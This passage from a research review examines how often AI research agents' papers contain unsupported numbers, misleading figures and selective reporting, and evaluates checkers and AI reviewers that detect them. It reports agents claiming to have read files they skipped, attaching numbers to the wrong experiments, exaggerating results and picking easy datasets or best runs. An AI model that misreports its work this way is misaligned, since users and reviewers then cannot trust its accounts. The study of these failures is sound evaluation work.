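Six trajectories showed no lenient self-verification, and the other 52 all did. All six came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 trajectories in the sample. The published list includes no trajectories by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from the audit whether the strongest agent checks its work more carefully. We also can't conclude that poor checking caused the integrity failures, because most of the sample came from agents that failed on every paper, leaving too few successes for comparison.

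Evidence from outside research writing suggests that coding agents have a general tendency to claim work they didn't do. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or text files, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some files. In about four out of five of those runs (slightly more than half of all runs), it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In the runs with such claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in the runs where they opened every file.

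That task was much simpler than writing a paper, and a user could settle the question by checking which files the agent had opened. A research agent has more to manage, including plans, reruns and half-finished scripts, so it has more chances to lose track of what it did.

### Did longer runs produce better papers?

A long run could give the agent time to check its work, but it could also leave a messier set of files. At first sight, longer runs seem to hurt integrity. The median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed on integrity and 9.2 hours for papers that failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the running time was associated with an integrity score about 3.6 points lower out of 100.

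But the fastest agents were also the best. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 19.5, so comparing short and long runs mostly means comparing these agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fitted a regression that also accounts for which agent wrote the paper and which task it had. The difference per doubling shrank to about 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from roughly 2 points worse to 1 point better, so any remaining effect is small next to the gap of more than 40 points between the best and worst agents. Lee and colleagues also found no association when they compared each agent's longer runs with its shorter ones.

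Extra time may still help. The agents decided when to stop, and an agent may run longest on the tasks it finds hardest, which could hide a benefit. Testing this would require giving the same agent different amounts of time on the same task. The test might also need to change what the agent does with the time, since a checker that reads the wrong list will give the same answer however often the agent runs it.

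## Are the unsupported numbers invented or misplaced?

In 85 of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues graded, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records. This count doesn't show whether the agents invented those numbers or copied real ones from the wrong place.

Fabrication and misattribution need different remedies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that fabrication is a question of intent and calls for detection and sanctions. Misattribution is a record-keeping problem, and better tools could prevent much of it, for example by labeling result files descriptively and inserting numbers into papers directly from those files. The type of fault also affects how much to trust the rest of a paper. An agent that invented a result may never have run the experiment, but an agent that copied the wrong line probably did, and someone can correct the number.

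Earlier audits did not separate the two. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, for example, count misattributed numbers as fabrication.

### Labelling 256 numbers by hand

To find out which fault is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from papers in *Into the Unknown*. An annotator read each number in its sentence or table cell, next to the three entries in the agent's result files that matched it best, and could also open other files. The annotator then chose one of four labels:

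- **Traceable:** a result file gives this value, allowing for rounding, for the quantity the paper describes.
- **Wrong source:** the value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic.
- **Not found:** nothing in the files supports the value.
- **Not a claim:** the number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the software extracted it by mistake.

The team worked out the detailed labelling rules on a first set of ten papers, one of which had no usable numbers, and then applied them to eight new papers.

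| Papers | Traceable | Wrong source | Not found | Not a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 112 | 35 | 4 | 33 |
| New papers | 46 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 158 | 47 | 6 | 45 |

Without the 45 non-claims, 211 numbers remain, and 53 of them are unsupported. Of these 53, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files but belonged to something else.

The raw percentage needs correcting because the researchers deliberately drew about 40% of the sample from numbers that their automatic checker had certified, although such numbers make up a much smaller share of most papers. Each labelled number is therefore weighted by how many numbers it represents. If a paper has 100 uncertified numbers and the sample includes 10 of them, each counts ten times. After this weighting, 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

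Of the six numbers labelled "not found", some are quoted from earlier publications, some seem to be values that the agent worked out while writing and never saved, and some have no candidate source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say the files alone cannot show that any of them was fabricated.

A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers from the new papers and agreed with the first on 45 of them, a kappa of 0.89. Kappa was initially 0.75. After a consistency review with an AI assistant, the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases.

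Both annotators belong to the research team, and one person labelled the numbers from the first set of papers. When that person relabelled 20 of those numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 labels matched. Every change was toward "wrong source", so the first set probably contains more misattributed numbers than the table shows.

### Where the misplaced numbers came from

The wrong-source numbers fall into a few recurring patterns. Here is an example of each.

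| Pattern | Reported in the paper | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045, as an error of the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error (0.0453) in a different run |
| Wrong model | 0.9992, as the fidelity of the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline (0.99920) |
| Wrong averaging | A mean error over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
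| Wrong condition | 0.144, as the error of one control experiment | The error of a different version of the method (0.1437) |
| Unrelated line | 1.57, as the extra operations a quantum circuit needs | A timing line, "one_step 1.57 s" |
| Setting | 0.1000, as the result for an encoder | A training setting |

Fidelity measures how closely a quantum state matches its target, where 1 is a perfect match. Crediting the baseline's fidelity to the new method could hide a failure, and reporting one seed's result as the average of three could hide a lucky run. Other errors in the table could make a method look worse. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how often the errors favoured the agent's own method. That would be useful evidence about intent, because careless copying should help and hurt the method about equally often.

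They compare the pattern to human reporting errors, which are common and mostly inadvertent. For example, statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics printed in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half the papers it examined.

Studies of other AI systems describe similar mistakes. Meng and colleagues found a paper that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The research system had computed this number, but as an internal measure of its own. *MetaRigor* (2026), a study of agents that combine the results of clinical trials, describes an agent whose final table listed 42 deaths among 178 patients and 44 among 174 as deaths within 90 days. These were the deaths in hospital, and the published report of the trial, SELECT2, contained both sets of figures.

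### Why finding the value in the files proves little

The obvious automatic test is to search the files for the reported value. In the labelled papers, this test accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first set and 87% in the new papers. Misattributed numbers pass because they are in the files.

Most invented numbers would probably also match something in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 reported numbers and added 7 to the last digit of each, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Of these wrong values, 88% still matched something in the files. Agents save thousands of values, many of which match any given three- or four-digit number by chance.

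This weakens the finding that most unsupported numbers are misplaced. An invented number would often have matched a value somewhere in the agent's files, and the annotator would have labelled it "wrong source". The altered values matched about as often as the unsupported numbers did, so the 47 wrong-source numbers include an unknown number of coincidences. The 1.57 in the table looks like one, because an agent has little reason to take a count of operations from a timing line. The standard deviation and the baseline's fidelity look more like copying mistakes, because they describe closely related quantities. Without a count for each pattern, 47 of 53 is best read as an upper estimate of the number the agents misplaced.

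*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that AI agents misplace numbers. It asked three agents 540 questions about the official filings of US companies and investment managers. The agents had to quote and cite the lines they used, so the researchers could see where each number came from instead of searching for a match afterwards.

One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256 and cited a real filing. That filing lists 256 shares for one firm in the group, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645. Searching the filing for 256 would have wrongly confirmed the answer.

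Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. These errors made up 82% of the failing claims by Claude Opus 5.5, 77% of those by GPT-6 Astra and 68% of those by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The category is broad, since it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without the cases where a correctly computed result differed from the reference answer, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%. A financial analyst checked a sample of 152 failing claims against the filings and put 131 in the category.

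These agents only read documents and did arithmetic. They had no experiments to run, so they had less opportunity and reason to invent results than a research agent does. Still, the study shows that frontier models often copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing.

### A checker that looks for the right source

Since a matching value is not enough, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the files contain the number under a name that fits the sentence in the paper. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so the same files always produce the same verdicts.

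The checker first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it can't catch a paper that reports 400 training epochs when the logs show 320. It stores each number with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters of text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

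It then collects the values in the agent's result files, along with context such as each value's name and file path. It leaves out the agent's code and notes, because a number typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also ignores matches in bulk data, such as a table with more than 200 rows, because a paper's summary figures rarely come from there.

**Matching.** A stored value u matches a reported value v with d decimal places if u rounds to v:

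|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u, so that a stored 0.0804 matches 8.04%. In the entropy example, the paper reports 0.8749 and the file contains 0.87487. The difference is 0.00003, less than the allowed 0.00005, so they match.

**Context score.** Let C be the set of words in the claim's context and E the set of words in the context of the stored value. The score is

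s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two contexts share. The denominator grows with the length of the contexts, so a long, general description that overlaps with everything scores low. If several stored values match the number, the checker keeps the highest score, S. For 0.8749, the best match is "half_chain_entropy_bits", which shares words with the sentence in the paper and scores 0.38.

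**Decoys.** A number can score well by chance if the files contain many similar results with similar names. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, values that differ from the reported one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in both directions. For 0.8749 they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The p-value is based on how many decoys score at least as high as the real number:

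p = (1 + number of decoys with a score of at least S) / (1 + 10)

None of the 10 decoys for 0.8749 matches its score of 0.38, so p = (1 + 0)/11 = 1/11, or about 0.09. If the reported number fitted its sentence no better than the decoys did, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest. If one decoy tied with it, p would rise to 2/11, or about 0.18.

**Verdict.** The checker gives one of three verdicts:

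- *Certified*, if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. Because 2/11 is above 0.1, the number must beat all ten decoys.
- *Untraced*, if no stored value matches, apart from bulk data.
- *Unattributed*, if a value matches but the number fails either condition for certification.

The checker therefore certifies the entropy of 0.8749. The best match for the encoder result of 0.1000 is a training setting that scores 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker leaves the result unattributed. The annotators agreed in both cases, labelling 0.8749 "traceable" and 0.1000 "wrong source".

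The film-review study shows how a correct number can fail. Its abstract includes the sentence "Removing duplicates raises test accuracy from 84.2% to 85.0% (means of five runs)." Leaving out words like "from", the context has eight words. Suppose the context of the stored 85.0% is "duplicates, summary, test, accuracy". The two contexts share three words and contain nine different words in total, so the score is 3/(√9 × √8), or 0.35. The decoys include 84.2 and three of the baseline runs. Their contexts have "baseline" in place of "duplicates", so they share only two words with the sentence and score 0.22. Because 85.0% scores higher than its decoys, the checker certifies it.

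The baseline's 84.2% is just as correct, but it scores only 0.22. One of its decoys, 85.0, scores 0.35, and three others (84.0, 84.4 and 84.6) match individual baseline runs and tie with 84.2. Since four decoys score at least as high, p is 5/11, and 84.2% stays unattributed.

### How often the verdicts are right

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims. The annotators had labelled 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92% (margin of error 84% to 97%). In the new papers alone, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. The researchers set the two thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned them to the labels.

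This precision comes with low recall. After weighting, the checker certified 34% of the traceable numbers in the new papers and 39% of those in the part of the first set kept for testing. It certified 23% of all claims in the new papers and left the rest unsettled.

The annotators labelled 80 of the 126 uncertified claims traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than not. After weighting, 57% of the uncertified claims in the new papers and 72% in the first set were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified claims to a human reviewer instead of counting them against the paper.

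To see why the checker misses correct numbers, they examined 37 traceable claims that it had not certified:

- For 13, it found the right stored value, but the score was just too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and its other words diluted the overlap.
- For 6, the decoys matched equally well, as with the baseline accuracy of 84.2%.
- For 18, a different stored value scored highest, most often a log line or an entry with a vague name.

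The decoy test causes many of the misses. The context score alone would have certified 103 claims, 95 of them traceable. Adding the test removed 17 traceable numbers from the certified list and only one unsupported number. The test helps mainly against invented numbers. The context score alone would have certified 19% of the altered values, but with the decoy test the checker certified only 1.3%. Someone worried only about misattribution could drop the decoys and certify more of the paper.

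The researchers also tried replacing the count of shared words with a standard measure of similarity in meaning. At the same precision on the tuning data, this version certified only 21 claims in the test data, compared with 57 for the original. File entries often have names like "rel_l2_std", where only the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean, and matching exact words captures this difference better than comparing general meaning.

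Counting shared words has its own weakness because it ignores word order. If the film-review abstract had swapped its two numbers and reported a fall from 85.0% to 84.2%, the checker would still accept 85.0%, even though the sentence would then give it as the baseline's accuracy.

### Adding a language model

A language model can take word order into account, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested one as a verifier. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the same three stored values that the annotators had seen, and it chose one of the four labels for each number.

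Of the 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, 94 were traceable. The model recognised 91 of these (a recall of 0.97), and the checker certified 51. The checker's share is higher than the one third above because the sample over-represents certified claims and these counts are unweighted. Both methods had a precision of 0.89.

But the model was much worse at rejecting misattributed numbers. Across all 211 labelled claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted 7. The model's precision still looks good because most of the numbers are correct and it accepts nearly all of the correct ones.

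The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them helps. The published counts for the 129 claims give this breakdown:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Checker certifies | 51 of 52 traceable | 0 of 5 traceable |
| Checker does not certify | 40 of 50 traceable | 3 of 22 traceable |

Numbers that both methods accept are almost always traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having the checker certify what it can, then having a language model sort the rest for human review. Running the model on the certified numbers too might help, because all five that it rejected (top right cell) were unsupported, though five cases are very few.

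Even together, the methods leave a lot of checking to do by hand. They jointly accepted only 52 of the 129 numbers, and the share would be smaller in a typical paper, where the checker certifies less. The model was also given only the three stored values that the checker's search returned, so it could not have found the right value if the search missed it.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on all 135 papers and obtained results for 99, which contain 14,577 claims. Most of the other 36 had result files too large to store or to search within the time limit. The table also gives the judge's average integrity score (the share of integrity items passed) for the same 99 papers.

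| Agent | Papers checked | Claims per paper | Certified by the checker | Judge's integrity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 28 | 76% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 104 | 63% | 92.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 17% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 14% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 12% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 140 | 9% | 64.0% |
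| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 8% | 67.3% |

The two OpenAI agents are far ahead on traceability. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that these agents' numbers are more traceable, not just easier for the checker to match, because the checker's recall in the labelled sample was about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol (50%) as for all the other agents together (49%).

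That comparison can't support the conclusion, because the researchers drew about 40% of the sample from certified claims, which pushes the checker's measured recall toward the same value for every agent. The certified shares show that recall must differ between agents. If the checker found only 35% of the traceable numbers in every paper, at 92% precision, it could certify at most 38% of a paper's numbers, even if all were traceable. It certified 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must find a much larger share of their traceable numbers.

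The certified share therefore measures both how many of an agent's numbers are right and how easily software can connect its sentences to its files. Clear names in the result files help with both. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both report about 104 numbers per paper, but the checker certified 63% for one and 8% for the other, so the amount of data in a paper doesn't explain the gap.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to interpret. The judge rated its papers about as highly as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, close to the share for the agents that failed every integrity check.

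One possible explanation is that the judge checks too few numbers. Its rubric averages only about 2.4 items per paper on whether numbers can be traced, while a paper by Opus 5.5 contains about 151 numbers. Opus 5.5 failed 14% of those items, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% to 58% for the six agents that never passed the integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5's headline numbers are right but that many of its other numbers are no more traceable than those of the weaker agents.

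The other possibility is that Opus 5.5 reports its results correctly but in a form the checker can't verify. All four Claude agents have certified shares between 8% and 14%, although the judge's scores for them range from 60% to 93%. A shared style of writing or naming results could keep all four shares low. The researchers doubt that format is the cause, partly because 99% of the values in the Opus 5.5 papers occur somewhere in its result files. But that is weak evidence, since 88% of the deliberately altered values also matched something.

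They also read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified claims by hand and found support for both explanations. Some values were traceable but came from sentences crowded with numbers. The agent had computed others while writing, and these do not appear in any file. Fourteen claims are too few to estimate which explanation accounts for more of the unsupported numbers, and settling that would require a larger labelled sample of Opus 5.5's papers.

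## How are figures and tables checked for honesty?

A table or figure can mislead even if every number in it traces to the right file, because readers also draw conclusions from the layout, such as which row is in bold, how tall a bar is and where an axis starts. The table lists common faults and what a reader needs to spot them. Most of the examples come from the film-review study.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
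|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | Accuracy of 87.33% on a test of 500 questions | Arithmetic |
| Wrong average | Five correct scores with a mean of 85.4% instead of 85.0% | Arithmetic |
| Missing row | A second collection of reviews appears in the methods section but not in the table | The text |
| Wrong entry in bold | The new method's 85.0% in bold, next to a rival's 85.6% | The rest of the column |
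| Cut axis | Bars for 84.2% and 85.0% on an axis that starts at 84% | The axis labels |
| Unexplained error bars | No word on whether they show the spread of the runs or the uncertainty of the mean | The caption |
| Overstated caption | "Accuracy rises throughout training" under a curve that goes flat halfway | The plot |
| Unexplained smoothing | A smooth curve drawn from noisy measurements | The plotting script |
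| Plot not drawn from the logs | A curve typed into the plotting script | The plotting script and logs |

The cut axis makes the second bar five times as tall as the first, although the scores differ by only 0.8 points. The choice of error bars can change a reader's view just as much. Error bars that show the standard deviation of the five runs overlap, extending from 83.9 to 84.5 for the baseline and from 84.3 to 85.7 without duplicates. If they instead show the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, they are less than half as long and a clear gap separates them.

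### Arithmetic that needs only the paper

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), published by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers in 2017, checks whether a reported mean is mathematically possible for the given sample size. On a test of 500 questions, 436 correct answers give a score of 87.2% and 437 give 87.4%, so no single run can score 87.33%. Only 501 of the 10,001 two-decimal percentages from 0 to 100 are possible on such a test, so one picked at random would fail about 95% of the time.

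But the mean of several runs can take more values than the score from a single run. Three runs on the same 500 questions with 1,310 correct answers out of 1,500 would average 87.33%. That figure is therefore an error only if it comes from one run, and the test can't be applied to a paper that doesn't give the number of runs. The test also can't rule out any percentage with one decimal once there are 1,000 questions, or any with two decimals once there are 10,000.

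Psychologists developed the test for survey answers. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. That mean is impossible, because the nearest possible means are 174/25 = 6.96 and 175/25 = 7.00. The review attributes most impossible means to carelessness and few to dishonesty. *Statistical heartburn* applied the test to four papers about pizza from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, in which nearly all the groups had fewer than 100 people.

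The program statcheck does a similar job for significance tests. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association format, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". It then recalculates the p-value from the other numbers and compares it with the reported one, allowing for rounding. For example, it accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t-value of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055, but 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives a p-value just under 0.05.

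The program found about 258,000 results in 16,695 of the articles. Half of these articles had at least one p-value that didn't match the recalculated value, but only one in eight had a gross inconsistency, where the recalculated value changed whether the result was significant. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which could indicate a bias toward positive findings.

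When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles, statcheck found only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted, and 150 of those it missed were in tables. It is therefore poorly suited to AI-written machine-learning papers, which usually put their main results in tables.

As Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, both tests show only whether a paper's numbers agree with each other, not whether an experiment produced them.

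### Can the digits give away an invented table?

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) look for statistical signs that the results in a table were invented. Their dataset, FabTab, contains 1,173 AI-generated papers and 1,215 human-written ones, all about experiments on language processing. To make each AI paper, they gave a model the abstracts of related recent papers and had it write a complete new paper with results tables. The model ran no experiments, so it invented every result. GPT-4o wrote 976 of these papers, and GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which they reserved for testing whether their detector works on a newer model.

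Three doctoral students found the invented tables hard to spot. They judged 25 real and 25 invented tables and scored an AUROC of 0.66. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented table looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Huang and colleagues reason that a language model can easily imitate a table's skeleton (its title, headers and row labels) but has trouble imitating the irregular digits of real measurements. To test this, they use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. They calculate it once for the skeleton with the numbers masked and once for the digits alone. If z is the digits' perplexity minus the skeleton's, the mismatch score is

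f = sign(z) × log(1 + |z|)

For example, a skeleton with a perplexity of 6 and digits with a perplexity of 14 give z = 8 and a score of log 9, or about 2.2. A high score means the digits are unusual for such an ordinary-looking table. A paper's score is the median over its tables.

The detector also uses the table's shape, such as the number of rows and columns, and patterns in the numbers. On average, 42% of the columns in GPT-4o's tables rose or fell without interruption, compared with 19% in human-written papers. Human tables more often contained numbers that were the difference between two others, such as a gain over a baseline.

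With all these features, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written papers, it caught 93% of the invented ones. On papers by GPT-5.2, the AUROC fell to 0.883 and the share caught fell to 22%. If 100 of 10,000 papers were invented by GPT-5.2, the detector would catch 22 of them and wrongly flag about 500 honest papers.

The mismatch score contributed less than its prominence in the study suggests. Alone, it had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on which language model measured the perplexity, while the table's shape alone reached 0.96. Shape is evidence of who laid out a table, but it has little to do with where the numbers came from.

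Every AI-written paper in FabTab has invented data, and the researchers treat every human-written paper as real, so the detector may have learned to recognise AI writing instead of invented results. It might also flag a table that a research agent laid out from experiments it ran properly. To find out which it learned, researchers would need a third group of papers, written by AI from real experiments.

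Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It flagged 17 (1.2%), compared with the 73 expected from a threshold set to flag 5% of human papers, so the threshold evidently does not carry over from one collection of papers to another. Nobody knows whether any of the 17 contains invented data, and the researchers recommend the detector only for choosing which papers to check by hand.

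### Are AI reviewers fooled by misleading charts?

An AI reviewer can detect a cut axis only if it reads the labels as well as the heights of the bars. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* with 800 pairs of charts. Both charts show the same data, but one has a misleading design. A model answers the same question about each chart, such as how large the difference between two bars is, by choosing from seven ordered options.

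The Deception Score is the average extra error caused by the misleading version of a chart. If the right answer is option 3 and the model chooses 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, its error grows from 1 to 3, so the pair contributes 2. A score of 0 means the misleading design did not change the average error.

| Model | Cut axis | Two different axes | Inverted axis |
|---|---|---|---|
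| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.66 | 0.15 | 2.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

Turning an axis upside down shifted most models' answers by about two options, which was often enough to reverse the trend they reported. Truncating an axis had a much smaller effect, and almost none on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model's overall score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 (lower is better) when it wrote out the chart's data and axis settings before answering from both the image and these notes. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so current reviewers may do better.

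Reading a misleading chart correctly is different from warning a reader about it. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) collected 2,604 real charts labelled with 12 kinds of misleading design and concluded that detecting these designs remains "highly challenging". *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) covers 21 kinds and also found limitations in general-purpose models. Neither dataset consists of figures made by research agents.

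### Figures that contradict the text

A well-drawn figure can still disagree with the rest of the paper. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers pointed out between the text, figures, tables and equations of 353 papers. It turns these into multiple-choice questions, on which 21 models scored between 27.8% and 53.9%.

Those questions signal to the model that something is wrong. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint by asking six models for an ordinary review of the full PDFs of 31 of the papers. In one paper, the caption describes a setup that takes text as input, but the diagram shows a photograph as the input.

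Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The 3.3% is probably too high, because two AI graders decided which reviews counted, and when two of the researchers rechecked 19 of the accepted reviews, they confirmed only 10. The reviews also mentioned the flawed figure about as often as the nearest sound one (57.9% against 53.6%), so a mention is little evidence that the model checked anything.

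In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the help that the models received, with 186 reviews for each version.

| Help given to the reviewer | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0% |
| Name of the flawed figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4% |
| Both | 17.2% |
| Model first chose the three most central figures to check | 4.8% |

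The only thing that clearly helped was naming the flawed figure, and even then about four in five reviews missed the contradiction. The models' shortlists included that figure only 34% of the time, perhaps because the figures most central to a paper are not the most likely to be wrong. A reviewing tool could check every figure separately, but the study did not test this.

In 20 of the papers, the evidence of the problem was visible only in the drawing, such as in the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. None of the 120 reviews based on the text alone identified the problem. A tool that converts the PDF to text, as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer does, would miss such problems too.

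Figures can also make it harder for models to find errors in the text. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 48 errors that a reader could find from the text alone, and most models found more of them with the figures removed. The stronger models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did slightly worse without the figures.

### Redrawing a figure from the logged data

Audits have checked thousands of numbers in AI-written papers, but the evidence on the plots in them comes mainly from a few cases. Miyai and colleagues compared three papers by Jr. AI Scientist with the code and results, and found that two reported findings not evident from the figures. The writing agent tended to exaggerate how well its method worked. An AI model had reviewed the figures during writing, but its main task was to remove uninformative ones. It received only the images, captions and abstract, so it could not check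 the figures against the data.

For some experiments, the same team used software to convert result files directly into finished tables. This significantly reduced copying errors, although the team gives no figures. The agent could still misinterpret a correct table.

An auditor can similarly check a figure by redrawing it from the logs. In the film-review study, an auditor would take the ten scores from the result files, plot them on an axis that starts at zero, and compare the result with the published chart. Reading the plotting script would also show whether the agent had smoothed a curve, left out a run or typed in the values by hand. If the script is missing, the auditor can estimate the values from the image and compare those with the logs.

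Among the audits of AI-written papers, FabScore comes closest to checking whether figures are honest, because it looks for the data behind each plot. But it skips captions, and a plot that matches its data can still mislead if its axis is truncated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker reads only printed numbers, so it can't detect a false curve. None of the seven categories of integrity failure in *Into the Unknown* is specific to figures.

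Redrawing a figure also shows only that it matches its data file. The catalyst paper at Agents4Science included the data behind its figures, so the figures could have passed this check even if nobody had done the calculations.

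## Do AI-written papers report failed runs, selection and uncertainty?

A paper can mislead even if every number is correct and every figure matches its data, because the agent may have left out runs that would change a reader's mind. Omissions are the hardest reporting fault to check. FabScore and the checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues both start from a paper's claims and look for evidence behind them, so they have nothing to look up when the paper leaves out a run. An auditor has to list the agent's runs from its files and judge which ones the paper should have mentioned. That list is complete only if the agent kept the files from its abandoned runs.

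### How the best of ten runs looks like an improvement

Suppose that removing duplicates has no effect on accuracy in the film-review study. Every run then has an expected accuracy of 84.2%, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The agent trains the program ten times without duplicates and reports the highest score next to the baseline's mean.

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that is about 1.1 points, so the paper would typically report a rise from 84.2% to 85.3% even though the method does nothing. This is more than the 0.8 points in the original example. The agent would nearly always have a gain to report, since the chance that all ten runs fall below the mean is 1 in 1,024.

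| Runs tried | Average gain of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 1.8 points |

A reader who knows the number of runs and their spread can subtract this luck, but a reader who sees only 85.3% cannot.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset exaggerates results more than choosing one run overall. Suppose the agent tests on four collections of reviews, and the scores on each vary independently. If it picks the single run with the best average, the expected false gain is about 0.5 points. If it picks the best run for each collection, the expected false gain is 1.1 points on each, and probably no single run achieved all four scores.

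Significance tests can mislead readers if the agent reports only the test that succeeded. If it runs ten independent tests of changes that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents complete tasks on a computer, includes a real example of selection. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had the results of six models, and after each attempt it saw the error in predicting each of the six from the other five. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. The researchers published both errors. Publishing only the error on the six models would have given a false impression,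 even though the number was correct.

### Four tests of two research agents

Luo and colleagues tested whether two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, make choices like these without being asked to. They invented the task so that the underlying models could not remember it from training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes that a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they knew how hard each dataset was and the best score anyone could honestly achieve.

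One test had agents pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names but were listed with the best accuracy achieved so far on each. The AI Scientist-v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see those accuracies, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. Both agents chose before running any experiments, so neither was picking the datasets on which its own method had done well. But results on four easy datasets make a method look better than results on a representative set would, and the reader of the paper cannot see the other 16.

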